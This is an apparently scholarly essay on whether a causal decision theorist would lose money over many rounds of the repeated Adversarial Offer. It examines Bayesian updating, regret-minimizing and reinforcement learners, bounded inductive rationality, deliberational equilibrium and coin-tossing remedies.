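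Stefánsson gives a version of the proof that works backward from the last bet. After 99 bets, the colleague could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer than when he started. If he would refuse another bet at every point in that range, he should prefer 99 bets to 100. The 99th bet is then the last, so by the same reasoning he should prefer 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none. Each step assumes that if someone would prefer to leave out a bet whatever the outcome of the earlier bets, he should prefer the package without it. Stefánsson argues that defenders of risk aversion have good reason to reject this assumption, since the gains and losses in a package can offset each other.

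Samuelson's colleague and the critics of CDT both reason from what is nearly certain to happen in the long run. The colleague refuses a single bet but accepts a series of them because he will probably win. The critics condemn a series of purchases because the buyer will probably lose, and then condemn the single purchase as well. Samuelson's objection applies to either inference if it rests only on how likely a gain or loss is and ignores its size.

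The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is risk-neutral and his gains and losses add up, so if he uses the same probabilities throughout, a hundred bets are worth a hundred times as much to him as one. He would take Samuelson's coin bet once, for an expected gain of $50, and a hundred times, for $5,000. Risk neutrality is also a modest assumption at these stakes. Samuelson notes that an expected-utility maximizer will accept a favorable bet if it is small enough, and suggests that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

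The boxes also contain no jackpot to compensate for the losses. After a thousand rounds, the buyer's best possible result is a gain of $2,000, and his forecast of −$250 already includes the chance of every such gain. We can therefore repair premise 3 by limiting it to near-certain losses that no rare gain makes worthwhile. Judging what is worthwhile need not reopen the dispute about expectation that the argument was supposed to avoid. The causalist and the evidentialist make the same forecast before the run begins, so critics can use it without assuming EDT.

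### One policy or a thousand purchases

The repaired premise implies that the series of purchases as a whole is irrational. The argument relies on premise 4 to conclude that a single purchase is irrational too, but this premise can be read in two ways. It may mean that if buying is rational today, buying will be rational tomorrow for the same reasons. Causal decision theorists can accept this, since they think the buyer reasons correctly in round 1 and again in round 600. Or it may mean that if each purchase is rational when it is made, it is also rational to adopt the whole series as a single policy. The argument requires this second claim, which someone can reject while accepting the first.

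A risk-neutral buyer can add up the values of the separate rounds. But his valuations just before each purchase add up to a profit, while his forecasts before the run add up to a loss, so assuming risk neutrality does not show that the long-run loss makes each purchase irrational.

It may seem that judging the run as one policy would at least settle the matter against buying. It does not, if the buyer evaluates the policy causally after the seller has sealed her predictions. Suppose he stands outside the warehouse before the first round and considers three plans for the next thousand days:

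| Plan | Causal expectation |
|---|---|
| Refuse every day | $0 |
| Buy one box a day, choosing which on the day | −$250 |
| Choose now which box to buy each day, and stick to the list | at least +$500 |

If he leaves the choices to later, he forecasts his usual total of −$250. If he chooses the boxes now, writing the list is his present act, so under CDT he should not treat it as evidence about what is in the warehouse. He lists the better box for each day, and the thousand choices together have a causal expectation of at least $500. Once he has written the list, he treats it as evidence of what the seller predicted, and his forecast drops to −$250.

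Treating the run as a single policy can therefore reproduce the disagreement about one box on a larger scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion about the original offer. They find that an agent following a modified version of CDT that evaluates whole policies would avoid the sure loss from paying to cancel the sale. But when there is only one decision to make, the policy of buying a box is the same as the act of buying it, so the agent still buys and loses money on average.

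The answer changes if the buyer evaluates his policy before the seller makes any predictions. A policy of refusing is then worth $0 and a policy of buying −$250, because his policy affects her predictions. Casper judges decision theories similarly, by asking which one a utility maximizer would want to commit to in advance. By that standard, the buyer should refuse. A causal decision theorist can agree that committing to refuse would have been best, but deny that he should therefore refuse once the boxes are in the warehouse.

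Oesterheld and Conitzer raise a further difficulty for rules that look back to an earlier standpoint. Suppose the modified theory requires an agent to follow the policy he would have committed to before the first decision in the scenario. In Newcomb's problem, if his first decision comes after the predictor has inspected him, the theory requires him to take both boxes. Now suppose that on the day before the inspection he decides whether to eat a peppermint. His first decision then comes before the inspection, so the theory requires him to take one box, although the peppermint has nothing to do with the money. In the repeated offer, a critic who relies on an earlier standpoint would have to explain why the buyer should adopt that standpoint.

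### Which alternative to compare the loss with

Ahmed connects single choices with sequences in another way, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Causalists often defend two-boxing with a principle that forbids an act if the agent knows it would leave him worse off than some alternative he can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of choices. Under the extended principle, an agent should not make a series of choices if he knows in advance that an identifiable alternative series would be better for him.

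The sequential principle seems to fit the repeated Adversarial Offer well. The buyer does not know that any particular purchase will leave him worse off than refusing, because the box might be full, but he is nearly certain that a thousand purchases will leave him worse off than a thousand refusals. If near-certainty is enough, the run violates the sequential principle, even though no purchase in it violates the rule for single acts when compared with refusing.

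But the principle also condemns refusing. Suppose the buyer refuses every day, and the seller predicts this correctly three times in four. On each day she predicts correctly, both boxes are full. If he had bought B1 every day from the same warehouse, he would have found $3 at least three quarters of the time and gained an average of at least

0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25.

Over a thousand rounds, refusing would almost certainly leave him worse off than buying B1 every day would have, by $1,250 or more on average. A steady buyer leaves behind a full box whenever the seller predicts his purchase correctly, so taking the other box each time would also have gained him an average of at least $1.25 per round. Each of these policies does worse than some other policy would have done with the same boxes, so the principle gives the buyer no reason to prefer refusing.

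The critic's argument is stronger if it compares people who actually follow the policies. Buyers lose an average of 25 cents a round, and refusers lose nothing. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks we should group choices by what the agents know when they choose. Buyers and refusers have the same information about the offer, so on this view they face the same choice and the refusers handle it better.

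Schwarz would group choices by the relevant facts outside the agent's control, which here include the contents of the boxes. Someone the seller expects to buy B1 faces one empty box and one full one, while someone she expects to refuse faces two full ones. Comparing their earnings is therefore no fairer than comparing those of one-boxers and two-boxers, and a causalist can say that the refuser passed up $2. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his way of grouping choices, but thinks Ahmed has none either.

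Repetition adds a near-certain loss that both sides predict. It does not settle whether to compare that loss with what refusers earn or with what the buyer would have earned from the same boxes. On either comparison, though, refusing every day would have done better than his actual purchases, which makes his position more awkward than the two-boxer's. Buying the other box each time would have done better still, but he cannot count on that result. If he had planned to do that, he would have expected the seller to predict it three times in four, and would have forecast the same $250 loss. Refusing is the only plan whose result he can be sure of before the first round.

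## The view that the agent would learn from the record and stop

Armstrong claims that a causal player in his game of "zero," "one" and "leave" can never learn how well the predictor predicts him. The player believes that the predictor predicts other people well, but he gives himself at least an even chance of beating her whatever happened in earlier rounds, so he keeps playing. If the same holds for the Adversarial Offer, the buyer will keep buying no matter how many rounds he loses.

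Some readers replied that any agent can notice its losses and apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, so an agent that never learns is a straw man. Others replied that a decision theory only selects an act given the agent's beliefs, so if the beliefs are wrong, the fault lies in how the agent formed them. On either view, a competent causal agent should learn from its losses and stop.

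Both replies assume that the losing buyer has a false belief that the evidence could correct. We can test this assumption by writing out the evidence.

### The record after a thousand rounds

Suppose the buyer has bought each box 500 times. The seller predicted 750 of these purchases correctly, and whenever she was wrong, she had predicted that he would buy the other box. She opens both boxes after each round, so he can see what was in the one he didn't buy.

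| | Rounds | B1 full | B2 full |
|---|---|---|---|
| He bought B1 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| He bought B2 | 500 | 375 | 125 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

He can also work out what other plans would have earned from the same boxes:

| Plan | Full boxes bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What he actually did | 250 | −$250 |
| Refuse every time | none | $0 |
| Buy the same box every time | 500 | +$500 |
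| Buy the other box each time | 750 | +$1,250 |

An evidentialist will point to the 500 rounds in which the agent bought B1. The box was full in a quarter of them, so buying it lost an average of 25 cents per round. A causalist will point to all 1,000 rounds. B1 was full in half of them, so buying it every time, with the contents of the boxes unchanged, would have made an average of 50 cents per round. This is also the causal expected value of buying B1 for an agent who thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box. The record therefore confirms both figures, and an agent who accepted both at the start has no reason to give up either.

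The buyer can learn how accurate the seller is. Suppose he starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After seeing her predict 750 of 1,000 purchases correctly, he will estimate her accuracy at just under 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and be practically certain that it is above two thirds. So Armstrong's claim, taken literally, is false of this buyer.

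But he will still buy, because the causal argument for buying does not depend on the seller's accuracy. If he learned that she was right 99 times in 100, the causal expectation of the better box would still be at least $0.50. If he noticed that the box he leans toward is usually empty, he would only lean toward the other.

So updating by Bayes' theorem gives the agent true beliefs but doesn't make him stop. Since his beliefs are accurate, the claim that bad beliefs are to blame also fails. One reply in the same exchange was that a CDT agent would do better if he falsely believed that his choice affected the prediction. To stop buying, he has to change either his beliefs about causes or the rule by which he chooses.

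### Suspecting a trick

One objector thought the agent would stop buying if it concluded that the predictor was cheating. If a buyer believes that the seller moves the money after the buyer chooses, he has a good causal reason to refuse, because buying a box would then tend to empty it.

The record can lead him to this belief if he was suspicious from the start. Say he begins 95% sure that the seller is merely guessing. He gives 4% to the possibility that she moves the money after he chooses, and succeeds three times in four. The remaining 1% goes to honest prediction with an accuracy of 0.75. After a typical hundred purchases, with 25 full boxes, the results are about 480,000 times less likely if she is guessing than on either of the other hypotheses. He drops the idea that she is guessing, and is left 80% sure of cheating and 20% sure of honest prediction. If he thinks either box equally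 likely to be full in the honest case, the causal expectation of a purchase is

0.8 × (−$0.25) + 0.2 × $0.50 = −$0.10,

so he refuses. He would do so whenever he thought cheating more than two thirds likely.

A causal buyer who updates by Bayes' theorem has now stopped buying, but only because he has become falsely confident that he is being cheated. His losses do not favor cheating over honest prediction, because both hypotheses lead him to expect the same results. He still thinks cheating is four times as likely as honest prediction, as he did before the first round.

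Better evidence about whether his purchases move the money would strengthen the agent's causal case for buying, and he would start again. He could ask a friend to note what is in the boxes before he chooses, then compare the notes with what he finds afterward. If the seller is honest, the two will match every time, and he will soon be sure that his purchases don't move the money. Under the terms of the Adversarial Offer, he knows this from the beginning.

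### Adding an arrow from the choice to the prediction

Armstrong has proposed a modified theory, which he calls ACDT, that would let the agent change its causal beliefs without suspecting a trick. It uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, CDT deletes every arrow that leads into the choice and then calculates what would follow from each option. ACDT also deletes these arrows, but then allows new ones from the choice to anything else in the graph, including the prediction. The agent keeps the graph that best predicts its experience and chooses by the usual causal calculation. Armstrong takes no position on what the added arrows represent.

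For the boxes, a graph with no connection between the buyer's choice and the prediction implies that half the boxes he takes will be full. The true rate is one in four, which a graph with an arrow from his choice to the prediction can fit. A hundred typical purchases again favor the graph with the arrow by about 480,000 to one. Once he adopts it, he values a purchase at −$0.25 and refuses.

However, a third graph fits the record just as well as Armstrong's, and it is the true one. In this graph, the buyer's disposition affects both his choice and the seller's prediction, and the choice does not affect the prediction. ACDT selects the graph with the added arrow only because it has already deleted the arrow from the disposition to the choice. Causal decision theorists delete that arrow to work out what an act would bring about, but they do not use the resulting graph to forecast their own results,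 as we saw with the buyer who expects to lose $250. Armstrong answers that deleting the arrows was just as arbitrary as adding new ones, and that the new ones repair some of the damage.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, made a similar point earlier. Philosophers usually give the agent a model of the world and ask what it should do, whereas a real agent has to learn its model. Her example is AIXI, an idealized learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. She argues that AIXI would learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because it would come to predict that taking one box makes the money appear. She adds that the "causal" relationships in AIXI's model are not the same as physical causation.

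Whether such an agent still follows CDT depends on what it means for an act to affect something. In the ordinary, physical sense, today's purchase cannot affect boxes that have stood in a locked warehouse for a year, so an agent that assumes it can is no longer following CDT. If an act "affects" whatever the best predictive model connects with it, the agent still follows CDT, but it does what EDT recommends here, and for nearly the same reason. This seems a poor defense of CDT, since its supporters wanted to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates.

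A less drastic revision appears in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), where the agent's decision theory, rather than his act, has a causal effect on the prediction. The effect can range from none to fully determining the prediction. This is sensible causal reasoning, because a predictor may well respond to how an agent makes decisions. But a causal agent in this model still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even where a different theory would have made him richer. A buyer who revised his beliefs this way might wish to follow another theory before the seller next inspects him, but he would have no new reason to refuse the boxes already in front of him.

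### Regret and learners that randomize

Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed act would have earned against the same sequence of box contents. Regret can be calculated without knowing what the learner believes about causes. The buyer in the record lost $250 and would have made $500 by always buying the same box, so his regret is $750.

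Someone who refused all thousand offers would have even more regret. If the seller predicted 750 of his refusals, both boxes were full in those rounds, and at least one was full in each of the others. The box that was full more often was therefore full at least 875 times. Buying it every time would have made at least $1,625, so his regret is at least that much, although he lost nothing and the buyer lost $250. Regret compares acts with the contents of the boxes held fixed, just as CDT does, so minimizing it is a different goal from avoiding the buyer's loss.

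There are learners whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever is in the boxes, a property known as Hannan consistency after the statistician James Hannan. They achieve it by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. One of them, EXP3, needs to see only the payoff of the act it took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a bound on its regret over n rounds with k possible acts:

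√(7nk ln k)

when payoffs lie within a range of 1. Here there are three acts and payoffs span $3, so the bound is about $456 after 1,000 rounds, or 46 cents a round. After 100,000 rounds it is less than 5 cents a round.

This guarantee cannot hold if the seller stays accurate. At least one box is full in every round, so one of the two must be full at least half the time, and always buying that one makes an average of at least 50 cents a round. A learner with almost no average regret must therefore make nearly 50 cents a round. But a buyer whose purchases the seller predicts three times in four loses an average of 25 cents on each. So the seller cannot stay accurate against this learner, because she cannot foresee its random draws. Under the terms of the offer, however, the buyer cannot randomize.

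The guarantee fails if the learner is deterministic, because a seller who knows how it works can calculate each choice in advance and leave that box empty. The learner then gains nothing in any round, whereas always buying one of the boxes would have paid at least 50 cents a round on average, so the learner's average regret never falls below 50 cents.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show the same with a Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take a sure payoff of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the sure payoff and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the sure payoff earns 1/2 a round, but its regret is also 1/2, since the other option would have paid 1 every time. An agent that alternates halves its regret to 1/4, the lowest possible, but also halves its earnings. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer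 find it implausible that rationality should require this.

### Counting the opponent's response

Arora and colleagues object to ordinary regret for a different reason. It compares the learner's actual choices with alternatives while holding the opponent's behavior fixed. But an opponent who adapts to the learner might have responded differently to those alternatives, so the comparison can describe a situation that could not happen. A learner can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look as bad as the option it chose.

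They propose policy regret instead, which compares what the learner lost with what he would have lost by following the best fixed plan from the start, with the opponent responding to that plan. Suppose the seller uses play-based predictions and soon learns to anticipate anyone who always buys the same box. The best fixed plan is then to refuse. The buyer who lost $250 has a policy regret of $250, and the steady refuser has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. He need not, because the steady refuser has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of at least $1,625.

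This advantage disappears when the predictions are sealed. A different plan would have faced the same contents, so policy regret equals ordinary regret. Under policy regret, a loss therefore counts against the buyer only if his earlier purchases helped to cause it, and a causal decision theorist would draw the same distinction.

Even under play-based predictions, an agent cannot always learn to refuse. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some adaptive opponent who makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their opponent picks an act that the learner might take in the first round. If he takes it, she penalizes him in every later round whatever he does, so nothing he learns afterward can help him.

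If the opponent's memory is short, however, Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep its policy regret small by repeating each act for a block of rounds and judging it by its average payoff. Suppose a seller looks at the buyer's last five choices and, if they are all the same, predicts that choice again. A buyer who tries a single purchase after five refusals will find a full box and gain $2, but he can't infer from this what regular buying would earn. If he buys B1 fifty times in a row, at most the first five purchases can make money, so he loses at least $35 on the block, while fifty refusals cost him nothing. Learning in blocks is slower, and for EXP3 the bound on regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds instead of the square root.

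Ryabko and Hutter proved a more general result in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008). They consider environments that respond to everything the learner has done but let it recover from its mistakes. For any countable collection of these environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average in every one. The obstacle to learning is a mistake the learner can't recover from, such as provoking the opponent who holds a grudge.

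A causal buyer who understood the seller with the five-round memory could do better than refuse forever by refusing five times, buying one box for a gain of $2, and starting again. He would be refusing in order to make his next purchase profitable. But if the seller's accuracy on his purchases stays at 0.75 whatever he did earlier, five refusals don't make a sixth-round purchase any more profitable, and he no longer has this reason to refuse. A causal buyer gains by refusing only if it makes the seller less accurate about his later purchases.

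### Learners that compare average results

Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate of the average reward for each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another to keep the estimates up to date. In the Adversarial Offer, such a program's estimates would soon show an average loss of about 25 cents for buying either box and no loss for refusing, so it would stop buying.

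Experimental evidence from Newcomb's problem also supports the view that an agent would learn from the record. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that several standard learners settled on the option with the highest expected utility when they played the problem repeatedly. It suggests investigating techniques from causal decision theory (CDT) for situations where this is undesirable. The suggestion is apt because these learners do not follow CDT. They value an act by what happened when they took it before, which amounts to estimating its conditional expectation from experience.

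Learners also need the right reward to stop buying. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose overseer computes its reward as the expected utility of the chosen action. The agent's behavior depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. A CDT overseer would credit buying the better box with at least 50 cents every time, so a learner rewarded this way would keep buying it. The program above stops only because its reward is the money it finds.

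The result also depends on exactly what the seller predicts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, note that if she predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, the situation is an ordinary learning problem. They study a predictor who knows the agent's policy (the probability with which it would take each act) but cannot foresee which act it will draw, so its occasional experiments will surprise her.

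In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that is almost certain to take one box receives 10 for doing so. If it experiments with taking both, it receives 15, because the predictor did not expect the experiment. The learner therefore shifts toward taking both, the predictor notices, and the rewards fall to 0 for one box and 5 for both. Taking both still looks better, so the learner can keep doing it.

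Bell and colleagues prove that, in general, any policy a learner settles on must be ratifiable if its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate. This means that every act it takes must have the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards vary continuously with the policy, although a learner may never settle on it.

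Refusing the Adversarial Offer is not ratifiable against such a seller. If she knows that the buyer is set on refusing, she predicts it three times in four and fills both boxes. If her mistakes name B1 and B2 equally often, each box is full seven times in eight, so a surprise purchase gains an average of

0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625.

Refusing gains nothing, so by the theorem no learner of this kind can settle on it permanently. Buying B1 every time isn't ratifiable either, because B2 would then be full three times in four. The only ratifiable option is to choose between the boxes with equal probability, and a learner that always favors one act over the others cannot do that.

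Suppose the learner has the record above. It has bought each box 500 times and lost $125 on each, so each box's average return is −$0.25. It now refuses, except that in 1% of rounds it experiments by buying a box, choosing B1 or B2 equally often. The box it buys usually contains $3, because the seller expected a refusal. It takes about 77 experiments with a given box, or about 15,400 rounds, to bring that box's average back to zero. The learner then judges the box worth buying again and starts to buy it regularly. The seller notices the change, and the purchases go back to losing 25 cents on average. The box's average soon falls below zero, and the learner returns to refusing until further experiments raise the average again.

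Over a long run, the learner loses very little. Each experiment gains $1.625 on average, which covers the loss of 25 cents on each of about six and a half ordinary purchases, so the learner roughly breaks even. If it experiments in 1% of rounds, it ends up buying in about 7%. If it experiments less and less often, the share of rounds in which it buys shrinks toward zero, although it never stops buying for good.

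This agrees with a result Bell and colleagues prove about learners that always favor one act while experimenting less and less often. If such a learner takes several acts in a lasting share of rounds, those acts must do equally well when each is taken all the time. Always refusing earns $0 and always buying loses 25 cents, so the learner cannot settle into a fixed mixture of the two. It also cannot settle into buying alone if it keeps trying refusal at ordinary moments, because refusing would always look better. So if its proportions settle at all, it must refuse in nearly every round.

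Learners' choices need not settle in other games. Bell and colleagues ran learners on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds, against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. The learners experimented in 1% of rounds and kept switching their favorite move, in cycles that kept growing longer. Bell and colleagues believe the proportions of moves never settle, but they have not proved it.

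A recent program avoids these cycles by comparing whole policies instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Newcomb's problem, with $10 and $1 in the boxes, the program took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. If it could not randomize, the same method would make it refuse the Adversarial Offer in the first round. This is not evidence that losses teach an agent to stop, because the program starts with a full description of the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it has nothing to learn in this test.

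### Following hypotheses that keep their promises

The best argument that the agent would learn to stop comes from the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Oesterheld and colleagues developed alongside their Simplified Adversarial Offer. The theory sets a standard for agents that face a long series of decisions with limited computing power. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward.

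An agent must meet two conditions to count as rational in this sense. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

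Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised out of its wealth, and receives the reward that actually results. No hypothesis can bid more than it has. When the agent is offered the boxes, a hypothesis that recommends buying B1 and promises 50 cents will win some early auctions, but it loses an average of 75 cents each time and soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that promises $1.25 from whichever box the agent was not going to buy does even worse. When it wins, the agent buys that box instead, and the seller predicts that purchase three times in four as well. The hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises nothing breaks even every time.

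Their most relevant result is that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some amount in each round, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. Refusing guarantees $0, so if each purchase loses 25 cents on average, the share of rounds in which the agent buys must shrink toward zero. The agent doesn't need to randomize, and it doesn't refuse in order to influence later predictions, since the theory concerns only the reward in the current round. The result therefore holds even if the seller sealed the boxes before the first round.

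The guarantee applies only in the long run and allows any amount of loss before then. The auction gives every hypothesis a small continuing allowance, so those that recommend buying can still be tested from time to time, though more and more rarely.

Such an agent is not a causal decision theorist. Oesterheld and colleagues say that agents of this kind generally choose as EDT recommends and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Their theory deliberately does not define what an untaken option would have paid. Of the four results in the thousand-round record, the agent could therefore use only the −$250 it received and the $0 it could have had for certain. A causal decision theorist would ask why it should ignore the other two, $500 and $1,250.

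## The view that the agent would change how it chooses

A buyer can accept the terms of the offer, value the boxes as CDT requires, and still change how he gets from those values to a choice. He might deliberate longer, toss a coin to pick the box, or commit himself in advance. Other proposals change the decision rule but still agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. Some of these remedies turn the loss of $250 over a thousand rounds into a gain, while others leave it unchanged.

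### Deliberating to a balance

The buyer described so far consults his credences once, finds the better box and buys it. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that this misapplies CDT. Joyce holds that an agent should act on his valuations only when they reflect all the freely available evidence about what his acts would cause, and that this evidence includes his own leanings. He compares an agent who ignores his leanings to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card.

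Joyce relies on a model of deliberation that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1990. The agent starts with a credence for each act he might perform. He calculates each act's causal expectation and averages these figures, weighted by his credences. He then becomes more confident that he will perform the acts with expectations above this average and less confident about the rest. If someone has predicted his choice, this shift is evidence about the prediction, so the expectations change and he has to calculate again. He stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where further calculation would not change his credences.

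Suppose the buyer is 90% sure that he will take B1 and 10% sure that he will take B2, and that when the seller is wrong about a purchase she has named the other box. His probability that B1 is full is

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30,

so B1 is worth −$0.10 to him and B2 is worth $1.10. He begins to lean toward B2. A cruder reasoner might now switch to B2, then back to B1, and so on without end, as *Death in Damascus* observes of a similar dilemma. Skyrms's agent moves gradually. One updating rule that Joyce gives multiplies each credence by the act's expectation and divides it by the average, on a scale where the worst payoff is zero. Under this rule, the buyer's credence that he will take B1 falls from 90% to 79%, then to 68%, 59% and 55%, and it approaches 50%. At 50% he thinks each box is full with probability 1/2, and both purchases are worth +$0.50.

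Deliberation also leads him away from refusing. If he starts 80% sure that he will refuse, and otherwise equally likely to take either box, he thinks both boxes are probably full and values each at $1.40. After ten steps of the same rule, his credence that he will refuse falls to about 1%.

Joyce developed his account for a different case, due to Andy Egan, in which deliberation does make the safe act acceptable. You can shoot a despot, but you may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. If you think you have a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting looks worth 2. As you lean toward shooting, you become more confident that you have the lesion, until its probability reaches 25% and shooting is worth no more than holding fire. With the boxes, leaning toward one purchase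 only makes the other look better. The buyer ends up balanced between B1 and B2, each still 50 cents better than refusing, so he may not refuse, even though only refusing would avoid the loss.

### Why no choice is ratifiable

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best, by causal expectation, once the agent is sure he will make it. We can test each option by supposing that the buyer has made up his mind:

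| He is sure he will | Value of buying B1 | Value of buying B2 | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Refuse | +$1.625 | +$1.625 | $0 |

The last row assumes that a seller who wrongly expects a purchase names each box equally often. In every row, some other option is better than the one the agent has settled on, so none of the three options is ratifiable.

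Some causal decision theorists hold that only ratifiable acts can be rational, which would leave the buyer with no rational act. Joyce rejects that requirement and says that, at the balance, an agent may choose any act to which he still gives some credence, or any random mixture of such acts, even though he knows he will regret it. Regret is warranted only if it would survive learning all the relevant facts, and the agent can't be sure before choosing that it would. Joyce thinks the causal expectations at the balance already properly account for this doubt.

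Repetition makes this answer harder to accept. At the balance, the buyer thinks that if he buys B1, there is an even chance he will have good reason to regret it. Yet over a thousand rounds he will have good reason to regret about 750 of his purchases. Joyce could point out that B1 is empty in only half of all the rounds, including those in which the buyer took B2. But the buyer knows from the start that the beliefs he forms just after each purchase, unlike the beliefs he acts on, will match what is in the boxes he takes home.

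Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses Skyrms's model because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He tentatively suggests that to decide is to end one's deliberation with certain credences in one's acts. Decision theory is then used to evaluate those credences rather than the acts, which he admits is odd. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases this proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version. The choice between the two versions makes no difference to the buyer's money, since both leave him evenly divided between two purchases.

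### How the tie breaks

A buyer who is evenly divided between the two boxes must still choose one. Perhaps he takes whichever comes first in the alphabet, or whichever he is looking at when he runs out of patience. If the seller can predict his choice three times in four, the buyer loses an average of 25 cents a round, the same as before he learned to deliberate. If she cannot predict it at all, she is right only half the time and he gains an average of 50 cents a round.

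Schwarz recommends staying undecided in the second situation, and notes that the buyer will then do better than an evidentialist who refuses. In the first situation, he thinks the buyer has no equilibrium. He explains the idea in *Dicing with death*, which treats indecision as a state with its own value. Normally this value is the average of the values of the options the agent is undecided between. But if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, the undecided buyer should expect to lose $0.25. The even division is therefore unstable too, because given the buyer's present beliefs, choosing B1 outright looks worth +$0.50, and even refusing looks better than staying undecided.

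We could say that decision theory has no advice for such a buyer, a possibility Schwarz takes seriously. His total over a thousand rounds would then depend on what he did without advice. Or we could rank the unstable states by their own values, as Schwarz also suggests. Being settled on refusing is worth $0, while being settled on either box, or predictably torn between them, is worth −$0.25. A buyer who followed this ranking would refuse every time and lose nothing.

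For the three settled states, however, these values are the conditional expectations that EDT uses. So the buyer would follow EDT's ranking whenever causal deliberation failed to settle. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that choice is ratifiable and the extra rule would not apply.

### Letting a coin choose

If the buyer tosses a fair coin that the seller can't predict, he no longer depends on an obscure feature of his own psychology. At least one box is full, so the coin leads him to a full box at least half the time, and he gains an average of at least

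0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

When exactly one box is full, each round is Samuelson's coin bet at a hundredth of the stakes, with $2 to win and $1 to lose. After a hundred rounds the buyer has about one chance in 2,300 of being behind, and after a thousand he can expect to be about $500 ahead. The seller can't recover her profit by changing the sum in the boxes. She loses money on average with any sum above $2, and a buyer at the balance will refuse any smaller sum. He doesn't need a perfect coin, since he profits from $3 boxes as long as she predicts him correctly less than two thirds of the time.

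Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never requires a buyer to toss a coin, so having one available doesn't guarantee that he avoids the long-run loss. The causal expectation of tossing the coin is the average of the two boxes' expectations, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In the earlier example, where the buyer valued B1 at −$0.40 and B2 at $1.40, the coin toss is worth $0.50, so he should take B2. When the two boxes look equally good, CDT allows him to toss the coin, but it also allows him to choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

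If B1 always contains an extra cent, a buyer who thinks each box equally likely to hold the $3 strictly prefers B1, and CDT no longer permits him to toss a coin. The deliberating buyer's credences shift until the boxes have equal expected value again. If the seller's accuracy is 0.75, this happens when he is about 50.3% confident of taking B1. He is then indifferent, so CDT permits him to toss the coin again, but he still has no positive reason to do so.

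### Penalties for tossing

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a seller who discourages the buyer from tossing a coin to choose. She may be able to predict that he will toss even if she can't predict how the coin will land, and she could then leave both boxes empty. This removes the guarantee that at least one box is full, which was the whole causal case for buying. An orthodox buyer who suspects that she expects a toss may now refuse by ordinary causal reasoning, so the penalty can protect him and leave her with no profit. It does more harm to a buyer who insists on ratifiable choices, because once he is sure that he will toss, he thinks both boxes are empty and would rather keep his dollar.

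The seller can get her profit back if she can both predict the buyer and watch him. She fills the boxes as usual, then removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values it at about −$1 and rules it out. The buyer therefore chooses a box without the coin, for the same reason as in the original offer, and again loses 25 cents a round. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think detecting a toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. They also sketch a more complicated scheme that requires no watching, in which the seller raises the sums to offset the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty.

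These penalties are for tossing a coin, which the buyer can do or not do whatever theory he holds. They are therefore closer to a casino's rule against counting cards than to a fine for believing in CDT. This answers the complaint that the penalties are unfair because a seller could make any theory look bad by punishing people for using it.

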